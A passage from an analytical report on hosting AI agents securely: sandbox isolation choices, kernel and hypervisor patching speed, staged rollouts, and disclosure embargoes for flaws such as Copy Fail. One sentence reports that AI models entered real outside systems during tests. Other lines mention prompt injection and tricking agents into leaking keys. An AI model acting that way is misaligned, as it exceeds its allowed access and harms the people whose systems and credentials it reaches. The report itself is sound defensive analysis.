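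Cosandal and colleagues consider the opposite pattern, in which each attacker attracts more attackers. If attackers multiply faster than defenders find and close flaws, the expected number of attacks has no upper limit, because a few flaws that stay open for a very long time dominate the average. They also examine a version in which attackers lose interest over time. Public records contain too few dated attacks on kernels to tell which pattern fits.

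The model also leaves out what happens after a successful attack. Arbaugh and colleagues distinguish vulnerable systems from compromised ones, and a patch alone does not repair a compromised system. If an attacker takes over a server on day 2 and leaves a way back in, rebooting into the fixed kernel on day 3 ends the server's exposure in the model but may not remove the attacker.

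## What does the gap imply for how agents are hosted?

An operator can greatly reduce the number of flaws that threaten its customers by changing how it isolates them from one another, but every method leaves some software to patch. In the model above, this choice changes λ, the number of exploitable flaws a year. An operator that relies on containers has to keep up with flaws across the whole Linux kernel. If it gives each customer a virtual machine instead, it has far fewer flaws to track, though these still include flaws in parts of the host's kernel.

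*AI Code Sandboxes*, by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, has the best measurements. They ran the same small data-analysis task in five products on one server. For each product, they counted the kinds of system call (a request to the kernel) that the isolation software made to the host. They also counted the flaws that became public in that software between May 2024 and May 2026.

| Isolation software | Type | Kinds of system call made to the host | Public flaws in two years | Actual or possible escapes |
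|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 62 | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 3 | 0 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 public flaws in the same two years, roughly 300 times as many as all five programs combined. Most of the kernel's flaws are minor or in code that a container can't reach, so the difference in risk is smaller. libkrun had no public flaws, probably because few people have looked for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign that the project automatically tests its code for flaws.

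### Containers on a shared kernel

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* show roughly how much patching a shared kernel needs. Between 14 March and 14 May 2026, Google published 14 bulletins, one every four or five days, about kernel flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges on its customers' container servers. From mid-February to early August, it published two about escapes through KVM.

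AWS does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate its customers, according to its bulletin on three flaws in runc, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025). Containers remain popular because they start quickly and need no memory for a second kernel.

Operators can harden containers by filtering the system calls programs make. But a general-purpose filter has to allow most of what programs might need, and its makers may not know in advance which part of the kernel is dangerous. Docker's default filter let containers reach the part with the Copy Fail flaw until version 29.4.3. On 27 May, Docker (2026) recommended the new version to anyone whose distribution had no kernel fix yet, and still counted Ubuntu among those distributions.

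Another form of hardening is the rootless container, where even the administrator has only an ordinary user's rights on the host. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes a laboratory test of the rootless containers that GNOME, a free desktop project, uses for its build jobs. In the test, the kernel blocked the Copy Fail exploit from gaining full control.

Stopping a takeover of the host is a real benefit, but it may not be enough to protect the other containers on it. AgentLair, a small service that hosts agents, traces the problem to memory that all containers on a host share, rather than to the privileges a program can gain inside its own container. Daytona's tests fit that explanation because they could affect other customers without an escape to the host.

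### A second kernel in front of the host's

gVisor keeps containers but puts a substitute kernel between them and the real one. It runs as an ordinary program, receives the container's system calls and answers most of them itself. Its own filter limits it to 84 kinds of call to the host, whereas Docker's default filter allows a container at least 361. As a result, Copy Fail and many similar kernel flaws are largely out of reach from inside gVisor.

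The operator still has to patch gVisor and the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. None of gVisor's three recent flaws allowed an escape, but its developers tend to release a fix long before they announce the flaw. For four flaws with CVE numbers from 2023 to 2025, the fix came out 165 to 458 days before the CVE. An operator that waited for a CVE number instead of installing every release could have got the fix more than a year late.

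gVisor also makes some work slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, reports that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The delay on connections hardly matters for an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from its model. Slow file access would matter more to a coding agent, which reads thousands of small files when it builds a project. Some build tools also depend on details of the real kernel that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly, as *Sandlock* (2026) points out.

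### Virtual machines, small and large

A microVM gives each sandbox its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits Copy Fail inside one controls only that sandbox. E2B runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. In *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, Srnka (2026) gives the separate kernels as the main reason E2B was safe. E2B also builds its own guest kernel and had left out the vulnerable part because agents don't need it. Companies that already use container tools can get a similar boundary from Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

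This arrangement leaves three things to patch: the program that runs the microVM, KVM, and any other code in the host's kernel that handles the guest's work. In PwnEscape, the flaw was in the third of these, networking code that the host's kernel ran for every sandbox. This contradicts *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs and argues that an agent cannot reach the host's kernel because it deals only with the guest's. Counting system calls doesn't measure exposure through this kind of host kernel code, so Firecracker's low figure in the table makes it look somewhat safer than it is.

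Ordinary local flaws in the host's kernel still matter. Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which AWS describes as a second line of defence if someone breaks out of a microVM. The jailer confines Firecracker with standard Linux restrictions, which the host's kernel enforces. An attacker who got past Firecracker would be in much the same position as a program in a container, and could use an unpatched local flaw to remove the remaining restrictions.

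A Firecracker microVM starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). That delay is negligible for an hour of coding, but a 200-millisecond start would take up four-fifths of the total time for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. *Sandlock* aims to start in under 10 milliseconds for such short tasks, but it relies on restrictions built into Linux, so its sandboxes share the host's kernel, unlike microVMs.

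There seem to be no good public measurements of how many sandboxes of each type fit on one server, but the products' default settings suggest that memory allocation can matter more than the type of isolation. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's server had 64 GB of memory. If every sandbox kept its full allocation, that server would hold about 130 E2B microVMs at half a gigabyte each, but only three arrakis microVMs at about 19 GB each. Operators can fit more sandboxes by allocating more memory in total than the server has, because sandboxes rarely use all of it at once.

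A full virtual machine, the kind clouds usually rent out, can run a complete operating system. It generally starts more slowly and uses more memory than a microVM. It also usually has more simulated devices, each of which adds code that may contain a flaw. Large clouds have responded by redesigning the hypervisor. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes AWS's use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has certain properties. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes in the code it covers, but not in the firmware or other software around it.

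Confidential computing uses the processor to protect a guest even from its own hypervisor, which moves some of the patching to the processor's firmware. In April and May 2026, Google Cloud published three bulletins about AMD firmware flaws that a malicious hypervisor could have used against such protections.

### One machine for each customer

If a customer has a physical machine to itself, the memory holds no other customer's data for an escaped program to read. The KVM flaws of 2026 would not have exposed customers to each other on such a machine. The operator must still secure the firmware and the management network, and wipe the machine thoroughly before the next customer gets it.

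The customer's own agents remain a danger to one another and to the customer. An agent that installs a tampered package could use a kernel flaw to reach the secrets of every other agent on the machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied this situation, in which one company runs untrusted code on its own servers. They excluded services with many customers, so their results don't show which product best protects one customer from another.

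The main drawback of reserving a machine for one customer is idle capacity. A customer that needs a single workspace with 1 GB of memory would occupy a server with room for dozens. A reserved machine therefore suits a company that runs agents constantly better than one that runs a few jobs a day.

### Optional features add to the list

Operators that enable nested virtualisation can have more flaws to patch. Terra Security's researchers found that many cloud providers were safe from CVE-2026-99312 because they had not turned the feature on for AMD machines, according to The Hacker News. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, likewise says that cloud customers are not affected by Januscape if their provider doesn't allow nested virtualisation.

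A customer cannot protect itself simply by not using nested virtualization. Google Cloud warned that Januscape potentially exposed every virtual machine on an Intel server that supported the feature, even those that did not use it. Another virtual machine on the same server that did use it could attack the host they shared.

Demand for nested virtualization is growing all the same. In February 2026, AWS began letting customers run virtual machines inside ordinary rented ones (*Amazon EC2 supports nested virtualization on virtual Amazon EC2 instances*, 2026). Previously they had to rent a whole physical machine to do this. A small agent company can now rent an ordinary virtual machine and divide it into microVMs, which is cheaper, but the company must patch the kernel of the machine it rents while AWS patches the hypervisor underneath. If the company falls behind on patches, a customer that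 escapes a microVM still can't reach AWS's host, but it can reach all the company's other customers on that rented machine.

Some products leave the feature on without a clear need. Arrakis makes it available to programs inside the sandbox by default, so any agent can reach code that most agents never use.

Firecracker had a similar problem with a different option. Its developers initially left out a simulated PCI bus, then added one as an option for faster input and output. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in that option that might let an administrator inside a guest run code on the host under certain conditions. The option is off by default, and no AWS service was affected. Operators that had turned it on had to update Firecracker or turn it off and accept slower input and output.

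### What providers publish about patching

Providers describe their isolation in much more detail than their patching. The table compares what five of them have published about flaws in 2026.

| Provider | What separates customers | Published response | Dates for its own hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Containers | Copy Fail: patched or blocked on every host | Finished within 12 hours |
| AgentLair | Containers | Copy Fail: patching as fixes arrive | None |
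| E2B | MicroVMs | Copy Fail: sandboxes not affected | None |
| AWS | Virtual machines and microVMs | Copy Fail: update dates for services | None for the hypervisor |
| Google Cloud | Virtual machines | Januscape: live patching | Under way on disclosure day, no finishing date |

AgentLair was unusually candid in acknowledging that its use of containers put it in the high-risk group for Copy Fail. It said it planned to add gVisor or virtual machines but found them more costly and complex.

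Daytona needed to move quickly. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) reported 91 public versions of the exploit by the day after disclosure. AWS took longer over some services, and its *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) promised new versions of Fargate, a service that runs customers' containers, by 15 and 19 May, 16 and 20 days after disclosure. AWS had more time than Daytona because Fargate puts customers' containers in Firecracker microVMs. An attacker with Copy Fail could take over a guest's kernel but would need another flaw to reach a different customer.

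Google's response times also differed between its own hypervisors and its customers' container servers. Google was already live-patching its hypervisors when it published its Januscape bulletin on 6 July, the day of disclosure. But for Fragnesia, a flaw in the kernels of customers' container servers, it listed fixed Ubuntu versions on 16 July, 63 days after its first bulletin. A company that runs agents in containers on those servers can't assume that Google's fast hypervisor patching also covers the servers' kernels.

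Srnka suggests that customers of container-based services ask whether the provider has patched every host and how long the hosts were exposed. Those questions are worth asking E2B too. Its microVMs kept Copy Fail inside each sandbox, but they depend on a host kernel and Firecracker, and outsiders can't see which version of Firecracker its cloud service runs.

E2B publishes the version that companies can host themselves. In May 2026, its default version of Firecracker had not changed for 399 days and lacked the fix for CVE-2026-5747. That flaw affects only hosts with the PCI option on, so an old version is not always exploitable. Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona's default installation, by contrast, had an up-to-date runc. A provider that chooses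 stronger isolation does not necessarily patch promptly, so customers have to ask about both.

### Fresh sandboxes on an old host

Many services destroy an agent's sandbox when its task ends and start a new one for the next task. This removes any files or programs an attacker left inside. The new sandbox can also have a newer guest kernel if the operator has updated the image it starts from. AWS used this method after Copy Fail. Notebooks in SageMaker, its machine-learning service, received the fixed kernel if customers created or restarted them after 15 May.

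Destroying a sandbox doesn't change the host, which keeps running the kernel it loaded at its last boot. A host that runs 50 sandboxes at a time, each for ten minutes, and reboots every 28 days will run about 200,000 sandboxes on the same kernel. Each sandbox is new, but the host kernel has the same flaws throughout. If an attacker takes over the host, every later sandbox starts on a compromised machine.

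A short time limit does little to stop an attacker who has prepared an exploit elsewhere and needs only seconds to run it. Frequent new sandboxes may even help an attacker find a host that the operator has not patched. If 5% of a provider's hosts are unpatched and it places each sandbox at random, an attacker who starts *n* sandboxes has a chance of

1 − 0.95ⁿ

of landing on at least one of them. With 50 sandboxes, the chance is 92%. A provider that has patched 95% of its hosts may therefore still be quite exposed, unless it stops sending new work to the rest. Short tasks do make that easier, because a host that accepts no new sandboxes will soon be empty and ready to reboot.

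Operators also can't inspect an agent's code in advance. Companies often scan an ordinary service's container before running it and adjust its permissions to the program inside. An agent writes and downloads much of its code after the sandbox has started, so an initial scan would miss that code, and permissions that suit one task may break the next. An agent can also behave unsafely when the customer is honest. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had entered real outside systems during tests.

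### Are stolen credentials a likelier route?

Many agents hold passwords or access keys for code repositories, cloud accounts and other services. Someone who tricks an agent into revealing a key may not need a kernel flaw, and open internet access makes it easy for the agent to send the key out. On this view, operators who focus on hypervisors are strengthening the wrong part of the system.

Google's bulletins support this objection. Between February and July 2026, Google disclosed five flaws that could have let an attacker reach other customers' code, logs or models through mistakes in its own services. None involved the kernel or a hypervisor. A flaw in Firebase Studio, an online coding tool, exposed customers' source code, and Google suggested that users consider replacing any keys stored in their workspaces. Another flaw, in its Apigee service, could have sent an access token to an attacker's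 server.

Research on agents also concentrates on other dangers, particularly prompt injection and ways to make a model ignore its restrictions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers and divides an agent system into seven layers, none of which is the host's kernel. This emphasis reflects what researchers have studied, not how often each kind of attack occurs. There appear to be no public figures on how many attackers have stolen credentials from hosted agents.

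Credential theft is probably the more common route, since it takes less skill and no investigator has confirmed an AI-written kernel attack. But a stolen key usually exposes one customer, whereas an escape can expose everyone on the host. If theft were 50 times as likely as an escape, but each theft exposed one customer and each escape exposed all 100 customers on a host, escapes would still expose twice as many customers on average.

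An attacker who escapes a sandbox and takes control of the host can also read keys from the memory of every sandbox on it, and may find the host's own keys as well. Daytona had limited its hosts' keys so that each host could manage only its assigned sandboxes, but it still replaced all of those keys after Copy Fail as a precaution.

Some measures help against both routes. *Tracekit Box* keeps an agent's credentials outside the sandbox while still letting the agent use them, so a tricked agent has no key to reveal. Many operators also limit the agent's connections to approved domains. But if the keys and network rules are on the same host as the sandbox, an attacker who takes over that host can reach the keys and change the rules. Moving the keys to a separate machine would protect them better, although an attacker who controls the host might still use them through it.

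What to fix first therefore depends on who else uses the machine. A company that runs only its own agents on its own servers will probably gain more at first from narrower credentials and network limits than from faster kernel updates. A service that runs different customers' agents on the same machine needs those limits too, but its customers depend on it to patch the hosts, whereas they can restrict their own keys themselves.

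## How can the gap be shortened, and what does haste cost?

An operator can often protect its hosts within about a day by switching off the vulnerable feature, but installing a patched kernel on a whole fleet usually takes a week or more. A faster rollout makes it more likely that a faulty update will reach every server before anyone notices the fault.

| Method | Measured or estimated time | Main drawback |
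|---|---|---|
| Switch off or block the feature | Cloudflare: just over 1 day | Other software may need the feature |
| Live patch | Meta: about 1 week, or hours at full speed | Some fixes cannot be made this way |
| Reboot in batches | OVHcloud: 11 days; Cloudflare's routine: 28 days | Interrupts sessions or needs spare servers |
| Move every guest to a patched host first | OVHcloud's estimate: months | Needs spare servers for a long time |

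### Switching off the vulnerable part

Disabling a feature is quick because the operator doesn't need a new kernel, but it works only if the operator can remove the feature from the running kernel. Ubuntu could switch off the part with the Copy Fail flaw, but Red Hat builds that part into the kernel, so the workaround that Copy Fail's finders published had no effect on Red Hat's systems. Red Hat instead recommended a start-up setting, which a server reads only when it boots. Red Hat's customers could act before a fixed kernel existed, but they had to reboot once for the setting and again for the fix.

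### How live patching works

A live patch replaces individual functions, the named blocks of code that make up a kernel. The supplier compiles corrected versions of the affected functions, and the operator loads them into memory. The kernel then adds a redirect at the start of each old function, so that later calls run the new one. A task could fail if the code changed while it was halfway through an old function, so Linux switches each task only when it is not using any of the affected functions. Switching every task usually takes seconds, though one busy or sleeping task can delay the process.

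Most kernel fixes change only a few lines, which suits this method. But some small fixes are still unsuitable:

- A fix may change how the kernel arranges data in memory. The data already there has the old arrangement, and the new code would misread it.
- The faulty code may run only while the machine starts, so replacing it later does nothing.
- The detour may not work in the lowest-level code, which handles the switch between programs and the kernel.
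- The compiler may have copied a small function into dozens of others, and the live patch then has to replace all of them.

Fixes for processor flaws often affect that lowest-level code. DigitalOcean, for example, could not live-patch Safe RET.

A live patch also fits only one build of the kernel, so a company that runs 20 builds needs 20 patches. Suppliers eventually stop making live patches for older builds, so live patching postpones reboots but doesn't eliminate the need for them. A live patch also leaves the kernel's reported version number unchanged, so a scanner that checks only that number will list a protected server as vulnerable.

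### Batches and spare servers

To reboot a host without interrupting anyone, an operator stops sending it new work, waits for the current sessions to end, and restarts it. The time needed for a whole fleet depends on how many hosts the operator can take out of service at once and how long the sessions last.

A provider of agent sandboxes could shorten its patch gap considerably by limiting the length of sessions, or by saving a long session's state and resuming it on another host. Suppose the provider can spare 5% of its hosts at a time and a reboot takes 15 minutes. Patching the whole fleet then takes 20 rounds. If no session lasts more than an hour, each round takes at most 75 minutes and the fleet is finished within 25 hours. If sessions can last 24 hours, patching the fleet can take up to about 20 days.

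Automation helps with the rest. One administrator of more than 1,500 Debian servers eventually set 75% to 80% of them to install updates, hand over their work and reboot without human help, whether or not a particular update required a reboot. Assessing each new CVE was then no longer a daily job. The remaining servers presumably include those that are hardest to restart.

A provider of full virtual machines cannot wait for its customers to finish, since a rented machine may run for years, but it can use live migration. The hypervisor copies a guest's memory to another host while the guest keeps working, then pauses it briefly to copy what changed in the meantime. Guests that use a lot of memory and change it quickly are the slowest to move. The two hosts need compatible processors, and the destination needs enough free memory. These limits help explain why OVHcloud chose to reboot most of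 its hosts instead.

### When the update causes the damage

Kernel updates sometimes break servers, but there seem to be no public figures on how often. In January 2018, Canonical released an Ubuntu kernel to fix Meltdown, a processor flaw that had become public several days earlier than planned. Some machines could not start with the new kernel, and Canonical published a replacement within about a day. Later that month, Intel told customers to stop installing its processor update for Spectre, a related flaw, because the update was causing unexpected reboots.

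A hurried fix can also be incomplete. Hyunwoo Kim saw that the Copy Fail fix left related problems open, which led to Dirty Frag, and the Dirty Frag update did not fix Fragnesia. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another flaw, in code the Dirty Frag fix had missed, became public in October 2026. These cases don't prove that haste was to blame, because a developer with more time might have overlooked the same code.

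In November 2026, a series of outages drew public attention to the risks of patching. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified communications on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" after patching that followed the previous month's PHP alert. But the NSA said the outage occurred during scheduled routine maintenance, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

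Both accounts could be true, because installing patches is a large part of routine maintenance. But if the NSA was installing the PHP patches, it was not moving especially fast, since they had come out on 21 October, 27 days before the outage. The failure may have had more to do with restarting old systems than with haste. A reboot tests every change made since the last reboot, so a server that rarely restarts can fail for reasons unrelated to the latest patch.

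The evidence that hurried patching caused the other outages is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes banks in its headline, but JPMorgan Chase publicly attributed its outage to a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems. Apple blamed an internal update without saying what it was for. The US government said it had no indication that the outages were connected. Still, former security officials said in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime if staff are careless.

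Microsoft traced part of its 11 November outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It did not say whether the fix was for security. The defect caused no visible trouble for months, so even a cautious rollout over several weeks might not have revealed it.

### Staged rollouts

Most large operators update a few servers first, watch them, and then update the rest. A slow rollout limits the damage from a faulty update but leaves more servers open to attack. A simple calculation can be used to balance those two risks.

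Suppose an operator updates its servers evenly over *T* days, so the average server waits *T*/2 days. An attacker takes over a given unpatched server with probability *a* per day, and this is *r* times as costly as a server that breaks. The update is faulty with probability *q*, and staff take *d* days to notice a fault and stop the rollout, by which time a share *d*/*T* of the servers has broken. The expected cost per server, measured in broken servers, is

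cost = *arT*/2 + *qd*/*T*

The first part grows as the rollout gets longer and the second part shrinks. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*qd* / *ar*)

Suppose 2% of updates are faulty, staff need half a day to notice a fault, and a takeover does 10 times as much harm as a breakdown. If attackers take over one in 100,000 unpatched servers per day, the best rollout lasts 14 days. If a public exploit raises that to one in 1,000, the best rollout lasts 1.4 days. The risk of attack is 100 times higher, but the operator should go only 10 times faster because the update may still be faulty.

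Providers that host agents have two reasons to patch quickly. A takeover is worse on a shared host because it can expose every customer there, and an outage caused by a patch matters less if the interrupted tasks are short and easy to repeat. Providers whose customers run day-long tasks have more reason to be cautious.

The calculation assumes that faults appear before the rollout ends. A fault that appears later, as Microsoft's did, reaches every server no matter how the updates are paced during the rollout. The operator can then only prepare to undo the update quickly.

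An operator can also make the first batches small and the later ones large. Suppose it updates 1% of its servers immediately, another 9% after 12 hours, 30% after 24 hours and the last 60% after 36 hours. A fault that appears within 12 hours breaks 1% of the fleet, compared with 33% if the operator had updated servers evenly over the same 36 hours. The average server waits 30 hours for its patch instead of 18. The longer wait is usually worthwhile for a kernel update, because failures to start show up immediately.

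Skipping this step can cause widespread failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Windows security software to customers everywhere at once. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. The update was a data file, not a kernel patch, but the software that read it ran inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole machine.

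### Three days

Governments have started to require faster patching. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive that gives US civilian agencies three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws. Attackers' use of AI was part of the reason, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026).

The directive, BOD 26-04, replaces two older sets of rules. Under the old rules, agencies mostly had 14 to 21 days to deal with a flaw in the KEV catalogue, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a Taiwanese news report. The new deadline is 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, depending on the answers to four questions:

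- Is the system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does a successful attack give full or only partial control?

Agencies have three days to patch a publicly exposed system if attackers are already using the flaw and the attack can be automated or gives them full control. Agencies also have to check whether anyone has already broken in through such a flaw. They have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new rules fully.

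A three-day deadline is hard to meet. If a fleet's unpatched share halves at a steady rate, it has to halve about every 17 hours for 95% of the servers to have the patch after three days. Cloudflare's normal reboot schedule would cover 11% of its edge servers in that time. Many organisations will therefore have to disable the vulnerable feature first and install the fix later, which the directive allows.

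Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace (CyberScoop, 2026). Agencies had three days to deal with Fragnesia in October, which supports his first prediction.

But the KEV deadline ran only from the day CISA listed Fragnesia, 168 days after a working exploit became public. An agency could have left the flaw unpatched for 171 days after the exploit came out and still met the deadline. To be safe from a flaw like this, an agent host needs a deadline that starts when the fix or the exploit is released, whichever comes first.

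Private companies often aim to patch critical flaws within 7 days and others within 30. Amazon's security chief argues that such targets assume a delay between patch and attack that has disappeared. This is true of exposed web software like PaperCut, but for kernels the evidence so far comes only from tests. Still, a provider that runs strangers' code would be unwise to count on a 30-day delay.

### Who should have heard about Copy Fail?

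Operators can't install a fix that their distribution has not packaged, so the patch gap also depends on who learns about a flaw before the public does. The people at Theori who found Copy Fail reported it to the kernel developers, then published an exploit four weeks after the upstream fix became public, without warning the distributions beforehand. In their announcement, they told users to update and claimed that most major distributions were already shipping the fix, although Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Amazon had issued only advisories.

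Critics thought the finders should have warned the larger distributions through a private mailing list, whose members keep such warnings secret for at most 14 days. A member of Debian's security team said a warning would have helped the team prepare the fix for its older kernel. Theori's chief executive replied that coordinating every disclosure like this no longer works because AI now finds so many flaws.

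Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps run the kernel's security team, defended the project's part in this. He argued that the kernel is in so many products that nobody can fairly decide who should get early warnings, and that any list of recipients will leak. He suspects governments tolerate such lists because they leak. He also said that before the publicity, nothing made Copy Fail stand out from the many other bugs his team fixes every week. In his view, users should install each new stable kernel, and companies that sell support for older kernels should adapt the fixes themselves.

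The third point is the weakest in this case. The finders knew they had a reliable exploit and a publication date, even if the kernel team did not, and they could have shared both facts. A warning list could still be useful, even though Kroah-Hartman's first point shows that it will always be unfair to someone. Most Linux servers run one of a few large distributions, and anyone left off the list would have been no worse off than they were on 29 April.

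Advance warning could have saved several days. The stable release with the fix for Debian's kernel came out at 11:16 UTC on 30 April, and Debian announced its fixed package at 20:05, less than nine hours later, with a volunteer doing most of the work. Red Hat needed at most three days to build its kernels for October's TCP flaw once it treated the matter as urgent. With a week's notice, both could probably have had fixed kernels ready on the day the exploit for Copy Fail appeared.

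### When an embargo doesn't hold

Dirty Frag, disclosed the following week, shows why the kernel project has so little faith in secrecy. Kim followed the usual procedure for this part of the kernel. He told a closed group of security engineers how serious the problem was, while the fix went into a public code repository without any mention of security. Anyone could read the code, so the embargo hid only why the fix mattered.

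The embargo ended five days early. Brad Spengler, a security researcher who watches kernel changes, posted a link to the fix without comment. Another researcher, who uses the name _SiCk, inferred from the post that the fix repaired a vulnerability, worked out the details and published an exploit on 7 May. _SiCk had no inside information, according to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026), a blog post by a long-time chronicler of security flaws.

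Embargoes also broke before AI was useful for this work. Jericho lists several cases, including a supplier that published its advisory on the LogoFAIL flaws eight days early in 2023. Researchers have often found the same flaw independently, including one Windows flaw that at least six people or teams found in 2009. Jericho expects this to happen more often as people use similar AI tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, calls bugs found with AI "by definition not secret", according to the blogger Herm-an (2026).

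### A rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported an even shorter delay in August 2026. He had publicly proposed a fix for a flaw in an OCaml web library that could let outsiders read files they should not see. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. He used to expect a few days before such requests arrived, and considered a release within a week or two reasonable.

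Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents a vague description of the flaw and had them try to find it. Claude Fable refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Madhavapeddy concluded that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch was ready.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to the post and commented that existing open-source embargoes seem incompatible with discovery at this speed. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated the warning to a wider audience in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), writing that "a mere rumor of an exploit" is enough for an AI agent to find it.

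The experiment with agents is more convincing than the burst of requests ten minutes after the fix. Automated scanners constantly try this type of attack on websites, so the timing of the burst could be a coincidence. A count of similar requests in the preceding weeks would help settle that. The experiment does not depend on timing, though it was informal and its author already knew the flaw existed.

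The result also concerns an easy kind of flaw. An attacker can test a file-reading mistake in a web library with a single request, whereas Shehada and Qian's kernel exploits typically took a model many hours. A rumour about the kernel would probably shorten the search for a flaw much more than the work of exploiting it. Jericho cites a test by the security company Aisle that is consistent with this. Eight small, cheap models all detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Claude Mythos Preview had found, but Aisle had first isolated the relevant code for them, and a good hint can narrow the search in much the same way.

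### Six flaws without fixes

On 20 and 21 October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that buys reports of flaws, sent six reports on Linux flaws to maintainers and public mailing lists. Five concerned the kernel and one concerned a separate network manager. Several of the flaws had no fix in any released kernel on 24 October, when the security company Sysdig published its analysis.

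The most urgent was ZDI-CAN-33367, the flaw that the Dirty Frag fix had left open. It lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and the report on it included a working exploit. Mascellino reports that TuxCare, which sells Linux support, got the exploit to work on several versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. At the time, the flaw had no CVE number and no merged fix. Sysdig knew of no real attacks that used it.

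An operator of agent hosts could not have patched, however fast its reboots were. AlmaLinux had fixed kernels in testing by 23 October, but not yet for general use. Sysdig suggested restricting a kernel feature that lets ordinary users set up isolated environments. This should have stopped the published exploit, though TuxCare had not confirmed that it worked. Rootless containers need the feature, so a host that used them to protect itself from other flaws would have had to choose between the two defences.

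The disclosures differ mainly in what distributions knew before the public did:

| Case in 2026 | Private warning to distributions | State of the fix at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, 29 April | None | Upstream for 28 days, not yet in most distributions |
| Dirty Frag, 7 May | Yes, but it became public 5 days early | Public code, not yet in distributions |
| OCaml web library, August | None | Proposed publicly about 10 minutes before the first probes |
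| ZDI-CAN-33367, 20–21 October | None known | No merged fix |

### Shorter embargoes

A short embargo is more likely to hold than a long one. If there is a 5% chance each day that somebody leaks a flaw or finds it independently, a 7-day embargo will hold 70% of the time, a 14-day embargo 49% of the time and a 90-day embargo 1% of the time. The true daily chance is unknown and must vary widely. It is probably higher for a flaw that an AI model can find in an hour.

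Debian's nine hours and Red Hat's three days suggest that a distribution can release an emergency kernel within a week if it drops its normal schedule. A longer embargo would mostly give large cloud providers time to reboot before disclosure, as DigitalOcean did for Safe RET. That protects many customers but leaves everyone else vulnerable and uninformed in the meantime.

The embargo would do little unless the developers also kept the fix itself out of public view. According to a reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy's proposals include private development, continuous releases and temporary filters that block an attack before it reaches the software. But when kernel developers work on a fix in private, fewer people can review it, and it misses the automatic tests that volunteers and companies run on public changes, so a mistake is more likely to reach users.

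A short embargo is most justified for a flaw like Copy Fail, with a reliable exploit and an agreed publication date. Developers cannot arrange one for each of the thousands of kernel bugs that receive CVE numbers each year.

### Quieter fixes

Another approach is to publish the fix as usual without hinting that it matters for security. PentesterLab, a security training company, compares the problem to the Allies' use of broken German codes in the Second World War, when acting on every decoded message would have revealed that the codes were broken. PentesterLab (2026) still thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers overall, but finds that attackers have become far more capable.

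Not saying that a change fixes a security flaw probably hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can use a model to screen every kernel change for little money, even when the developer's notes reveal little. Distributions that choose fixes one at a time rely on labels to tell them which changes are security fixes, and they missed the fix for Copy Fail while it was unlabeled.

Some of this silence is accidental. Willison reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. His releases therefore come out without the number that many companies' scanners rely on, though an attacker can still work from the code.

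### Early access for defenders

AI companies can also give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has let selected companies and researchers use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Mozilla, Cloudflare and Oracle were among the users who praised the model, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

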